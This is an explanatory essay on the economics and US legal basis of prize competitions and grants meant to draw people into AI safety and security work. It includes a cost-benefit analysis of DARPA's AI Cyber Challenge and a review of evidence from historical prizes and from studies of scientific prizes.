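# Prize competitions and government grants as ways to steer talent toward AI safety and security

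## What are governments paying for when they offer a prize or a grant?

In a prize competition, a sponsor announces a reward in advance and pays it to whoever reaches a stated goal or does best by a deadline. With a grant, the sponsor pays before the work is done, based on a proposal. Governments and charitable foundations use both to get skilled people working on problems that companies pay too little to solve, including some in artificial intelligence (AI). Investment in making AI more capable still outpaces work on making it safe, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors.

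### Safety, security and what the market leaves out

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behaviour or through misuse. AI security is work to protect AI systems from attack and to use AI to protect other software and infrastructure.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead separate the two fields by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes on arrival to detect errors caused by noise on the line. Someone who intercepts the message could rewrite it and recompute the checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to guard against tampering. By this definition, a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code is a security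 problem, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count malicious misuse under safety.

The difference in skills between AI safety and AI security matters more here than the labels. Someone who breaks into software for a living could probably move into AI security much more easily than into training a model to have the right goals. The time, skill and income a person gives up by moving to a different problem, which economists call a switching cost, will differ a good deal between the two fields.

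Markets can underpay for safety and security work because a company pays for work only up to the value it gets from it. When much of the benefit goes to other people, too little of the work gets done, and this can be true even if the few people doing it earn excellent salaries. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues applies this to AI. Many of the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

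Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works the argument through in a formal model, and the result is less one-sided than the general story suggests. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Think of travel agencies whose booking chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee, the agencies add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

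c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b sets how expensive a shortage of training is, and β sets how quickly more data cures it. When the provider raises n, costs fall for every agency at once. But the provider has already spent the money by the time it negotiates the fees, and it recovers only the part of the saving that it can bargain for. So it may invest too little.

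The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because lower costs win sales from rivals. In this model, any shortfall in safety spending comes from the company that builds the underlying system. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the shortfall is presumably larger because the victims may not be anyone's customers.

Another problem is that research produces knowledge, so once somebody publishes a method for catching deceptive behaviour in a model, every competitor can use it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research in particular has upfront costs and benefits that spill over to everyone, which is the standard reason for public research grants. This argument is an inference from how research generally works and doesn't measure how large the shortage of such research is.

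The argument that the market underpays for AI security rests mostly on analogy, and it is weaker where organisations are protecting their own property. A laboratory that protects its own models from theft keeps most of the benefit, so it has no obvious reason to underspend, but a programmer who repairs a flaw in free software used by thousands of organisations keeps almost none. Repairing shared software is also becoming more urgent. The Singapore agenda by Bengio and colleagues reports that new AI models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent, and its priorities include faster patching and AI tools that favour defenders. If the market does underpay for security, the shortfall is probably greatest for shared software.

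### Who pays when, and who loses if the work fails

Funders who want to fill such a gap can pay for the attempt, which economists call push funding, or for the result, which they call pull funding.

Grants and contracts are push funding. *Prize competitions*, a guide from the US General Services Administration, describes how an agency usually chooses an organisation to do specific work and pays it as the work proceeds. If the idea turns out to be wrong, the funder loses its money but the researchers have still been paid. Because the funder commits money before seeing results, it must guess who will do good work.

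With pull funding, the funder only has to say what it wants, so it doesn't need to guess. Entrants cover their own costs while they wait for a result, and they bear the loss if they fail. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a literature review from an organisation that designs and runs prizes, presents this as a merit because innovators know their own methods and costs better than any funder does. The arrangement does benefit the funder, but it is less attractive to someone who has rent to pay and a job offer in hand.

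The main form of pull funding here is the inducement prize, or challenge prize, which a sponsor announces before the work starts. *Federal Prize Competitions*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, describes an old example. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs, more than four years of a French captain's pay, for a better way to preserve food. Nicolas François Appert won in 1809 by heating food in airtight jars, and had to publish the method to collect the money. That condition dealt with the spillover problem by letting everyone copy the method after the state had paid for it once.

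Sponsors run inducement prizes in two ways, which carry slightly different risks for them. In a race to a fixed target, the sponsor pays nothing unless someone reaches it. In a contest for the best entry by a deadline, the sponsor may end up paying for the best of a poor field, unless the rules set a minimum standard. In both, the sponsor bears the risk of having asked for the wrong thing, because a team can hit the target and deliver something nobody would want to use. Challenge Works summarises a 2018 model by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag in which entrants chasing a cash prize neglect whatever the rules fail to measure.

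A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, rewards finished work. The winner took the risk years earlier with no promise of payment. The prize can only influence people who hope to win a later one, and it points them towards a broad field rather than a particular goal.

The long wait for money is a weakness if the aim is to attract people who have other offers. Staged qualifiers partly fix this. The sponsor holds an earlier round, eliminates most of the entrants and often pays the survivors to continue. Entrants still cover their own costs in the first round, but the risk then shifts to the sponsor, which is financing teams whose final product may not work. The payment is pull funding for the qualifying round and serves as a grant for the months that follow.

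Small-business awards are push funding that governments reserve for small firms. In the United States, most of this money comes through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. The agency pays the firm to do the research it proposed, and so carries much of the technical risk. According to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026), SBIR and a related programme for joint work with universities and other research institutions have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 firms since 1982, or roughly $2.4 million a firm.

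Even here the funder can push some of the risk back onto the firm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), a new type of SBIR award, worth up to $30 million, requires the firm to match every dollar with new private capital or with federal money from outside the two programmes. Money up front also depends on the programme being authorised. SBIR's authority lapsed on 30 September 2025 and Congress did not renew it until the following spring, which froze billions of dollars. A federal prize is safer in this one respect because, under the general prize law, an agency may not announce a competition until the whole purse has been appropriated or promised in writing.

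Sponsors can also combine these kinds of funding. In its AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, offered awards to small businesses and prize money at both the semifinal and the final.

### The American legal footing

Congress authorized DARPA to award cash prizes in 1999 and extended that authority to the military departments in 2006. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, also allows the Defense Department to offer a procurement contract as the prize, and it requires a senior official to approve any competition that awards more than $1 million in cash. The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave the head of every federal agency a general power to offer prizes. The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, created in 1982, requires agencies that spend $100 million or more a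 year on outside research to set aside 3.2 percent of that budget for small firms. Eleven agencies currently take part.

Agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards in the 2022 fiscal year, more than a hundred times the roughly $37 million in prizes they offered under the COMPETES authority in 2018. The years differ, and the prize figure leaves out contests under other laws, including DARPA's, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

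Two conditions in the COMPETES law limit who will enter. Contestants must agree to "assume any and all risks" of taking part, including lost revenue and profits, except in cases of wilful misconduct by the government. And only US citizens and permanent residents can win cash, whether as individuals or as members of a group, so a foreign graduate student on a temporary visa cannot. The defence statute has no such citizenship or residency requirement. COMPETES also encourages entry by letting entrants keep their intellectual property unless they agree in writing to give the government a share.

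In law, the main stated purpose of prizes and grants is innovation. SBIR's stated aims are to stimulate innovation, use small firms for federal research, bring in disadvantaged people and get products to market. The GSA guide does list attracting new talent among the benefits of prizes. The closest the statutes come to this is a clause in the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section, which permits contests that encourage people to "change their behavior or develop new skills" with benefits that may outlast the event. So an agency may lawfully run a contest to move people into a field, but it is usually paying for some other deliverable and hopes to attract people as well.

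### Four tests of steering

It is hard to say whether the people moved, because "steering talent" can mean several things, four of which are worth distinguishing.

Entry means attracting people who were not already in the field. A security contest that draws forty teams, all of them AI security researchers, has brought nobody new into AI security.

Effort is how hard entrants worked on the problem after signing up. Low barriers to entry let in newcomers, but also people who submit work they already had. Hours worked, money spent and the quality of the entries all give some indication of effort.

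Additionality is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the prize or grant. Estimating it means working out what the same people would have done otherwise, perhaps by following applicants who only just missed the money. Few studies do this convincingly, as Challenge Works concedes. A prize meant to steer talent is supposed to shift activity from elsewhere, which economists usually count against a prize, so its benefit depends on what work people leave behind. It is a gain if a programmer leaves online advertising for AI safety, but there may be no gain if a safety researcher drops one safety project to enter a contest about another.

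Funding can have additionality without bringing new people into the field. A grant that goes only to established specialists, for example, may still pay for a study that nobody would otherwise have run.

Persistence is whether people keep working on the problem after the money stops. The difficulty of switching fields probably keeps some people out, but also gives someone who has spent a year learning a new field a reason to stay in it.

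A sponsor can judge entry and effort fairly well from its own registration forms and submissions. To judge persistence, someone has to follow up years later, and American law does not require agencies to do that. The COMPETES statute calls for a report to Congress every two years covering each contest's goals, prize money, methods, resources and contribution to the agency's mission, but the report does not have to cover where the entrants came from or where they went.

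Suppose a foundation offers $1 million for the best tool to detect poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered so that a model learns something harmful. Sixty teams enter, and forty-five come from outside the field, such as game programmers and people who detect card fraud for banks. Each of those forty-five teams works twenty hours a week for thirty-five weeks, and the winning tool works. The contest has attracted newcomers and got them to work on the problem. But a cloud company had been testing an equally good detector for its own customers since before the contest opened, and it releases that detector for free a month after the final. A year later, all forty-five outside teams have returned to their old work. The foundation can truthfully advertise 31,500 hours of work by newcomers, but AI security has no better tool and no larger workforce than it would have had without the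 contest.

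## When does entering a contest beat taking a job?

A programmer who enters a year-long contest gives up a year of other work for a chance at a prize. For one member of a team, entering beats the job if

p × V/k + R > w × t + c

Here p is the team's chance of winning, V is the prize money, k is the number of people who split it, and R is whatever the contest adds to the person's reputation and later income. On the other side of the comparison, w is the yearly pay the person gives up, t is the number of years the contest takes, and c is the person's share of costs such as computing bills.

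R is the hard term to estimate. It doesn't depend only on winning, since a losing team can still learn something an employer will pay for. It also doesn't matter to the entrant who that employer is, so somebody could sensibly enter an AI security contest to help them get a better job in online advertising, which isn't the outcome the sponsor wants.

### The sum for the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is a good example because the prize money is public. Teams had to build a cyber reasoning system, which is software that finds and repairs flaws in other software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Seven small firms shared $7 million of that in early awards, and the top seven teams at the semifinal in August 2024 won $2 million each. That left $8.5 million for the three winners of the final a year later.

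Suppose that 42 teams enter the semifinal and all have the same chance. Each team then has a one-in-six chance of $2 million, which is worth about $333,000 on average. A team that gets through has three chances in seven of a prize in the final, and seen from the semifinal that adds another $202,000. The total is about $536,000 a team. (The exact number of teams doesn't matter much. DARPA tested nearly 40 systems, and with 40 teams the figure would be $563,000.)

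Half a million dollars pays two friends well, but not a research group. One finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, was a team of students and professors from five universities. Core member lkmidas writes in the blog post *Two-year Recap* that about 15 people worked full time on the system for the final, and that the team also hired a few programmers from industry. Split 15 ways, $2 million comes to about $133,000 each, before the hired programmers' wages. A team can count on that only once it has qualified. Before the semifinal, a 15-person team with average chances can expect about $36,000 each.

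Whether that is good pay depends on how long people work for it. Suppose everyone works full time for a year before the semifinal, and for a second year if the team qualifies. The average entrant then works for 14 months, and the prize money comes to about $31,000 per year of work. The table repeats the calculation for better odds and for a smaller team. The figures exclude tax, costs and the small-business awards, and are based on an equal split of the $8.5 million among the three winners.

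| The team's prospects | Prize money per person per year, 15 members | Prize money per person per year, 5 members |
|---|---|---|
| Average chances throughout | $31,000 | $92,000 |
| Even chance of reaching the final, average chances there | $71,000 | $214,000 |
| Certain to reach the final, average chances there | $107,000 | $321,000 |
| Certain to win a prize in the final | $161,000 | $483,000 |

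Potential entrants will weigh these figures against salaries. The jobs site Orbyt Jobs (2026) estimated in April that AI safety researchers in the United States earn $195,000 on average, and that the middle half earn between $145,000 and $255,000. Such estimates are rough, and a leading laboratory can pay far more. In undated advertisements, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $500,000 for an alignment researcher, someone who works on getting models to pursue the right goals. It offered $380,000 to $500,000 for a researcher on the safety of AI agents and $250,000 to $445,000 for one on alignment oversight. All three jobs also came with equity.

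Even members of a 15-person team that wins a prize in the final earn less than the average AI safety researcher. If the team also won one of the seven early awards for small firms, worth $1 million on average, its members would earn almost exactly the same as that researcher.

A five-person team does better. If its members would otherwise earn $195,000, they break even with a 44 percent chance of reaching the final. If they would otherwise earn $250,000, the bottom of OpenAI's advertised ranges, they need a 64 percent chance. The contest looks more attractive to people on lower salaries, who probably include many government security staff and ordinary security engineers. At an illustrative $130,000, a one-in-four chance is enough. But five people probably can't build as good a system as fifteen, so they would also be less likely to reach the final.

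Someone who leaves a $195,000 job for a 15-person team with an average chance of winning loses about $192,000 on average. A better reputation could make up for this loss. If everyone who took part earned $50,000 a year more afterwards, they would recover it in just under four years. If only finalists got the raise, the average entrant would need 23 years. For well-paid people, the contest makes sense only if employers also value the losers' experience, or if the entrants have good reason to think they're much better than average.

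A doctoral student who enters a contest gives up no pay that year if their stipend continues. But according to a post by lkmidas, the members of 42-b3yond-6ug pretty much abandoned coursework, research projects and other hacking contests for the challenge. If that delays a degree by a year, the student loses a year of the salary they would have earned after graduating, though this loss comes later and is easy to ignore. Students also get more out of the contest because they have more left to learn. In the same post, lkmidas wrote of picking up lessons that courses and research alone would never have taught.

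DARPA's rules also affected R. To accept the prizes and compete in the final, teams had to agree to release their systems under an open-source licence. This reduced the incentive to enter for companies that hoped to sell their systems exclusively, but not for students who wanted future employers to read their code.

### Why more rivals mean less work from each

So far the odds have been fixed, but in a real contest they depend on how hard everyone works. Economists often model this as a raffle in which each unit of effort is a ticket. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, sets out a simple version with n equally able contestants and one award worth v. Each unit of effort costs c, and a contestant's chance of winning is their own effort divided by the total effort of all contestants.

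Take a contestant who has put in x while all the others together have put in Y. The chance of winning is x/(x + Y), and one more unit of effort raises it by about Y/(x + Y)². It pays to carry on as long as v times that increase is more than c. Since everyone is alike, Y equals (n − 1)x, and everyone stops at

x* = v(n − 1)/(cn²)

Each contestant spends a quarter of the award's value when there are two contestants, about 12 percent when there are seven, and 2.3 percent when there are 42. Individual spending falls because the more the other contestants spend in total, the less extra spending improves one contestant's chance of winning. But total spending rises, from half the award's value with two contestants to 98 percent with 42.

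This is a good deal for the sponsor but not for the entrants. If the $22.5 million on offer from the semifinal onwards were a single award, each of 42 teams would put in $523,000 worth of work to win $536,000 on average. The cost of the work already includes forgone pay, so entering beats the job by only about $13,000 for the whole team, and anyone who dislikes risk would stay in the job.

Whether all this spending is a waste depends on what the losers' effort produces. Myers adds a term w for the value to society of each unit of effort, whoever wins. A contest then beats handing out the award by lottery if w is greater than c. The open-source condition raised w for the finalists' work by letting other people use it. For steering talent, the relevant benefit is what the losers learned, which is valuable only if they go on to use it.

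Applying for a grant is also a contest, with similar odds but very different stakes. The major science funders that Myers compares approved between 11 and 33 percent of applications, and the average chance for a semifinal team was 17 percent. But the American professors in Myers's sample expected to spend only about seven hours a week raising money, and they kept their salaries while they did it.

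Real contestants aren't equal, and the people a sponsor most wants may be the first to drop out. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) covers raffle-type contests in which people value the reward differently, whether the reward is money, skill or reputation. Rank the contestants from the highest value to the lowest. Once the first p of them are in, the next one puts in no effort if

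v₍p+1₎ < (p − 1)/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/v₍p₎)

If ten people each value the prize at $1 million, the threshold is $900,000, so an eleventh who values it at $850,000 has no reason to enter. Having more valuable time has the same effect as valuing the prize less. If ten students whose time is worth $50 an hour are competing, an equally able engineer whose time is worth more than about $56 an hour does best by putting in no effort. The engineer would have a reason to compete only if they got more done per hour than the students or wanted something from the contest that the students don't care about.

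Both models assume people can adjust their effort an hour at a time, but most jobs don't allow that. An engineer usually has to resign or take leave to compete full time, which is a large sacrifice to make before doing any useful work. One who keeps the job has to work evenings and compete against teams that have all day. The models therefore probably overstate how many employed people would take part.

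They also assume that more effort reliably means a better chance of winning. This was roughly true of the AI Cyber Challenge. A team earned two points for an input that crashed a program and five for a correct repair, although lkmidas describes a 40-page scoring guide and rule changes that set the team back by days. A contest to find out whether a model has hidden goals would have no comparable test that everyone accepted. If winning depends more on the judges' taste, an extra month of work improves an entrant's chances less, so entrants will put in less work.

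### Prizes, patents and contracts

If entrants together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth, many of them presumably on the same ideas, the sponsor might do better to pick one team and pay it. The economist Brian Wright compared prizes, patents and research contracts in a 1983 paper that Challenge Works summarises at length. He argued that the choice depends mainly on what the funder knows. A funder who knows what an invention is worth and what it costs to develop should offer a prize equal to its value to society. If researchers know much more than the funder, a patent is better because the market sets the reward. A contract suits predictable work because it avoids duplicated effort.

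In Wright's model, prizes work best for moderately difficult problems when research capacity is scarce or the funder doesn't know how much exists. A prize that is too small attracts too little effort, and one that is too large pays for several teams to duplicate each other's work in secret.

Sponsors can't use Wright's rule to set prizes for AI safety research, because nobody knows what, for example, a reliable method for detecting deception in a model would be worth. A patent doesn't help much either if the people who benefit aren't the inventor's customers. The rule is easier to apply to AI security, where a sponsor can at least count repaired flaws and guess what a break-in would have cost. Wright also assumed that entrants care only about money, but Challenge Works cites later research in which they also respond to prestige and publicity.

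Much of the economics literature treats a prize as a way to buy out a patent, so that the inventor can't charge monopoly prices. For *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) gathered data on 66 prizes and concluded that this rationale had little to do with actual practice. In their framework, a prize suits a sponsor who can say what it needs but not which technology will provide it, and the riskier the research, the more of the cost the sponsor should cover or guarantee in advance. This framework is closer to what DARPA did, and it's a more useful test for safety research than Wright's, since describing a need is easier than pricing it.

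The usual worry about paying in advance is that the funder can't see how hard anyone is working. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015) examines whether this really makes grants inferior to prizes. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) starts from the same problem and adds that a court can't easily check whether research is good. A contest avoids both problems because the sponsor promises a fixed sum to whoever does best, and never has to measure effort or prove in court that the work was poor.

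### How many to admit and how many to pay

Taylor also found that the sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher works less as the number of contestants grows. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) found that for a large class of research contests, the best number of competitors is two. To fill those few places well, they proposed an auction in which the best-qualified contestants win the right to compete.

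This is sensible advice for a sponsor who wants to buy an invention, but it defeats the purpose of one who wants to move people into a field, because a contest limited to two entrants can attract at most two teams. An auction for places would also favour those with money and a record in the field. When nobody knows which approach will work, as in much of AI safety, having more entrants gives the sponsor more approaches to choose from.

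Limiting entry can reduce the effort it is meant to increase. In *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022), contestants differ in ability, and the sponsor can choose to admit only the ablest. Contestants who are admitted, like teams that reach a final, learn that they rank highly but also that all their rivals are strong. In this model the discouragement outweighs the encouragement, so the sponsor gets the most effort from the admitted contestants by admitting everybody. The result differs from Taylor's partly because the contestants in Taylor's model are alike, so getting in reveals nothing about the competition.

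The sponsor also has to decide how to divide the prize money. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, asked which division gets the most total effort from people who know their own ability but not their rivals'. The whole sum should go to a single winner unless each extra hour of work is more burdensome than the last, in which case several prizes may work better.

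A bigger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able people. A second prize encourages people of middling ability, who have a better chance of coming second than first, but the most able work a little less because they lose less by coming second. If each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, a bigger first prize wouldn't have made the most able work much harder, so the effort gained from the middle can outweigh the effort lost at the top. Moldovanu and Sela compare a single prize to an exam in which the top student gets an A and everyone else fails, so most of the class wouldn't study.

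The sixtieth hour of a working week is surely harder than the tenth, so several prizes look reasonable for a long research contest. Moldovanu and Sela's goal of raising total effort also suits a sponsor trying to build a field, though not one who only wants the best entry. But Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, found that making prizes more unequal can raise or lower effort, depending on the ratio of able contestants to weak ones. A sponsor opening a contest in a new field has very little idea of that ratio.

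The best way to divide prize money can also depend on luck. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, found that a single prize gets the most effort when extreme luck is rare. When extreme luck is more common, as with creative and innovative products, the sponsor should share the money among contestants. Safety research seems to fit this description, since one good idea may matter more than a year of careful work. However, researchers can often choose how much risk to take. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, allowed for this and found that a single prize gets the most effort, however the burden of effort grows.

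42-b3yond-6ug's mentor wanted methods that the team knew would work, because the system had to run for up to ten days without anyone touching it. Many of the other members wanted to try something new, but the team chose the proven methods. Other finalists built their systems mainly around language models, which the team had not expected to work. lkmidas came to think that DARPA was really looking for that approach.

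### People who cannot work unpaid

Moldovanu and Sela assume that entrants are risk-neutral, meaning that they value $100,000 for certain and a one-in-ten chance of $1 million equally. People with rent to pay prefer the certain money. Suppose that five friends each borrow $60,000 to live on for a year while they prepare for the semifinal. With average chances, their expected winnings are $536,000 in total, against $300,000 in living costs, so the contest is worth entering if they are risk-neutral. But they have a five-in-six chance of winning nothing and owing $60,000 each.

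People with savings, academics who keep their university salaries, and security companies that pay staff from other business can take the risk of entering a contest. Someone supporting a family on one salary probably can't, even with a better idea. The contest therefore selects partly for ability and partly for financial security, and organizers can't tell from the entry list alone how much each matters.

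Elimination rounds with interim payments help the teams that advance. After the semifinal, each finalist had $2 million to pay people for a year. DARPA and its partners also covered much of the computing. In the final round, each team had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computers and $50,000 for language models. According to lkmidas, budgets in the semifinal were hundreds of times smaller.

A payment halfway through a contest lets a team continue but gives it no reason to work hard afterwards. If a team could keep its $2 million whatever happened next, its only cash incentive in the second year was its expected share of the final purse, about $81,000 per person for a 15-person team with average chances. Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, explains that people in the early rounds work partly for the chance to compete for all the later prizes. By the last round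 no later prizes remain, so the survivors slacken off unless the top prizes are large.

Rosen argues for saving money for the end, but the five friends need it at the beginning. DARPA paid out about 62 percent of the $22.5 million at the semifinal, which favoured keeping teams going over rewarding the eventual winners. The finalists evidently had reasons to work besides the prize money, since the members of 42-b3yond-6ug kept working full time even though they might have won nothing more.

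Interim payments still don't help people who can't afford the first round. A sponsor could take $4.2 million from the purse and give each of the 42 teams $100,000 at the start. The average team would expect the same total as before, and the worst outcome would be much less frightening. But the remaining prizes would be 19 percent smaller, and in the raffle model each team's effort would fall by the same percentage. The payment would also attract people who wanted the money but didn't intend to build anything. To keep them out, the sponsor would have to choose among proposals, as it does with a grant.

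DARPA did this on a small scale. In March 2024, five months before the semifinal, it picked the seven small-business winners, including 42-b3yond-6ug.

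## What have prizes been measured to do?

Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, reviewed a list of about 200 prizes compiled by the consultancy McKinsey and found that sponsors had paid out on all but a handful. That is weak evidence that prizes work, because the winners might have done the same thing without them. Winning also didn't guarantee buyers. Whirlpool's energy-efficient refrigerator won a $30 million contest in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 refrigerators, and too few people wanted one.

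### What would have happened anyway

Williams shows how hard additionality is to measure using the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for a fast and cheap way to read human genomes. Several firms were already investing in better methods before the announcement. The sponsor had presumably picked the topic because it looked promising, and investors could see that too. Comparing progress before and after the announcement wouldn't help much, since the field was moving quickly anyway. To estimate what would have happened without the prize, researchers need a comparison, such as a group of technologies that had attracted similar investment before the prize.

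Timing also complicates measuring a prize's effect, because a prize can speed up something that would have happened anyway. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. Williams thinks the vaccine would probably have reached those countries eventually. But new vaccines have often arrived in poor countries 10 to 15 years late, so speeding one up saves many lives. Similarly, if a contest brings a student into AI security two years early, the field gains two years of work from someone who would have joined anyway.

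Williams found very few studies that dealt with this problem properly, and there still aren't many. Challenge Works, whose business is running prizes, has run more than 100 in the past decade. It opens its 2026 review by calling them "a proven tool to spur innovation", but concedes a few pages later that there is "a lack of robust empirical evidence" on whether they are effective. The concession is more credible than the opening claim because it goes against Challenge Works' interest.

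Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird reviewed the literature for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (2022). They found only one study, on farm machinery, that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on the amount of innovation.

### Ploughs, reapers and medals

From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered money and medals for better implements at its annual show. It announced a year ahead which machines it would reward, so inventors had time to respond. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. They sorted the entries and British patents into 12 categories of machinery, then checked whether a category had more entries and patents in years when the Society offered more for it.

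Between 1856 and 1872, the Society fixed a three-year rotation of prize topics in advance, so it couldn't choose each year's topic to match what inventors were already working on. Tillage and drainage came up one year, growing and harvesting the next, and preparing crops and cattle feed the year after. Inventors are unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle on their own. A modern sponsor with several topics could get even better evidence of its prizes' effect by drawing the order of topics by lot.

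Prizes did attract entries. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category went with 7 percent more entries, and each extra medal with 12 percent more. Doubling the number of cash prizes at the same average value brought 23 percent more (33 percent in the published version, according to Challenge Works), but making each prize bigger didn't attract more entries. The cash was worth only about a third of the sale price of a single machine, and inventors seem to have wanted a prize of any size that they could advertise.

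The effect on patents is harder to find, and Brunt and colleagues detected none over the full century. In the rotation years, doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1 percent, and an extra medal raised it by 8 percent. Among patents good enough that their owners later paid £50 to renew them, an extra medal raised the number by 18 percent.

This study doesn't show that medals work better than money, although people now cite it as evidence that they do. Its percentages aren't comparable, because one is for adding a single medal and the other is for doubling the cash. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years with surviving records, and it tended to offer extra cash in the same categories. Several of the medal estimates become unreliable after accounting for that cash. A medal was also worth money to someone who sold ploughs, while a safety researcher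 with nothing to sell can only use one to get a better job.

The study also tested directly whether prizes steered people between categories. During the rotation years, 705 people entered, 454 of them more than once, and 95 of those 454 changed category at some point. The prizes had no detectable effect on the odds of changing, either among entrants or among inventors in general, including those who took out farming patents without entering.

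This suggests that the extra inventions in one category didn't come at the expense of another, which is good news to an economist. But it's discouraging for a sponsor who wants to move people between fields, because the prizes seem to have got more work out of existing reaper makers without drawing in plough makers.

But 95 people is a small number to base either conclusion on, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The test can also only detect people who appear in the farming records at least twice. It would have missed a railway engineer who invented one good reaper and went back to locomotives, even though that would have been a success for the Society. In the abstract of the journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) say that redirected effort explains part of the gain, whereas in the draft they had said that it couldn't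 explain the gain.

Inventors may also have delayed patenting finished work until their category's turn for a prize, which would concentrate patents in prize years without increasing the total. Or they may have patented more because they were about to show their machines to competitors. Brunt and colleagues raise both possibilities and can't rule them out.

A gold medal in a category was associated with 36 percent more renewed patents among inventors who never entered the contests, which should interest a sponsor who can't afford to pay many people. Inventors apparently learned from the announcement alone where there was demand. If so, counting entrants understates a prize's effect.

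A second historical case is Meiji Japan, where organisers had awarded 1.2 million prizes, most of them without money, at 8,503 competitions by 1911, according to *Hybrid Innovation in Meiji, Japan* (Nicholas, 2013). Nicholas found that the competitions strongly increased patents, especially in less developed prefectures. Patents also increased in neighbouring prefectures relative to distant ones. Williams, citing an earlier draft, puts the increase in patents at around 30 percent. Kudymowa and colleagues give the study little weight because its estimates are imprecise and the setting is so unlike a modern contest.

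With about 140 prizes per competition, winning one can't have been a great honour. It seems at least as likely that the competitions worked mostly by letting people learn from each other's machines, which would also explain why the neighbours gained. If so, a sponsor hoping for the same effect from an AI contest should probably worry less about the prize money and more about whether entrants can see each other's code.

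### Do scientists follow a prize?

Patent data measure inventions, and the best source that counts people is a study of recognition prizes, which reward finished work. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) links 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to more than 11,000 research topics. It compares each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures including papers, citations and the number of scientists entering the topic.

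Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40 percent more papers than the comparison topics. They also had 37 percent more new entrants, meaning scientists publishing on the topic for the first time, and 47 percent more of the discipline's most-cited researchers. About 46 percent of the new entrants were publishing the first paper of their careers. The rest had already published on other topics, so they had switched topics or at least branched out.

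Prizewinning topics had 55 percent more incumbents, scientists who carried on publishing on the topic. This is the closest figure to a measure of persistence, but it counts people and doesn't measure the chance that a given person stays. A topic that attracts more newcomers will have more incumbents a few years later even if everyone leaves at the usual rate. Still, if the gap in newcomers widened gradually to 37 percent, newcomers alone can't account for a 55 percent gap in incumbents, so some people must have stayed longer or published more regularly.

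Jin and colleagues say that their tests don't establish whether the prizes caused the growth. They checked whether research funding explained it, using topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and found that it didn't. The harder problem is that the experts on prize committees may be able to tell that a topic is about to grow before the growth is visible in the number of papers.

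*The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared 7,353 prizewinners with scientists whose records of papers and citations matched theirs up to the year of the prize. The future winners had started writing more innovative papers four or five years before the prize, for example by combining earlier work in unusual ways. Matching on papers and citations missed that difference, and it could just as easily miss a difference between topics.

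Kudymowa and colleagues rely heavily on the study of topics and treat its percentages as effects of the prizes, which seems too generous. The prizes probably did cause some of the growth, since students can learn from them where the exciting work is, but the study provides no way to estimate how much.

Jin and colleagues also linked prizes to topics loosely, counting any topic on which the winner had published ten papers, whether or not the prize was for that work. They found more growth where the prize came with money, honoured recent work or belonged to a single discipline. A foundation could design an AI safety prize with all three features, but the extra growth might only reflect that such prizes tend to go to younger and faster-growing topics.

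The nearest equivalent for inducement prizes is Sigurdson's 2021 doctoral dissertation on the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. As Kudymowa and colleagues describe it, Sigurdson compared scientists who took part with similar scientists who didn't, in a sample of more than 1,600. Over the following ten years, the participants had 31 percent more distinct coauthors a year and were more likely to write with people from other disciplines.

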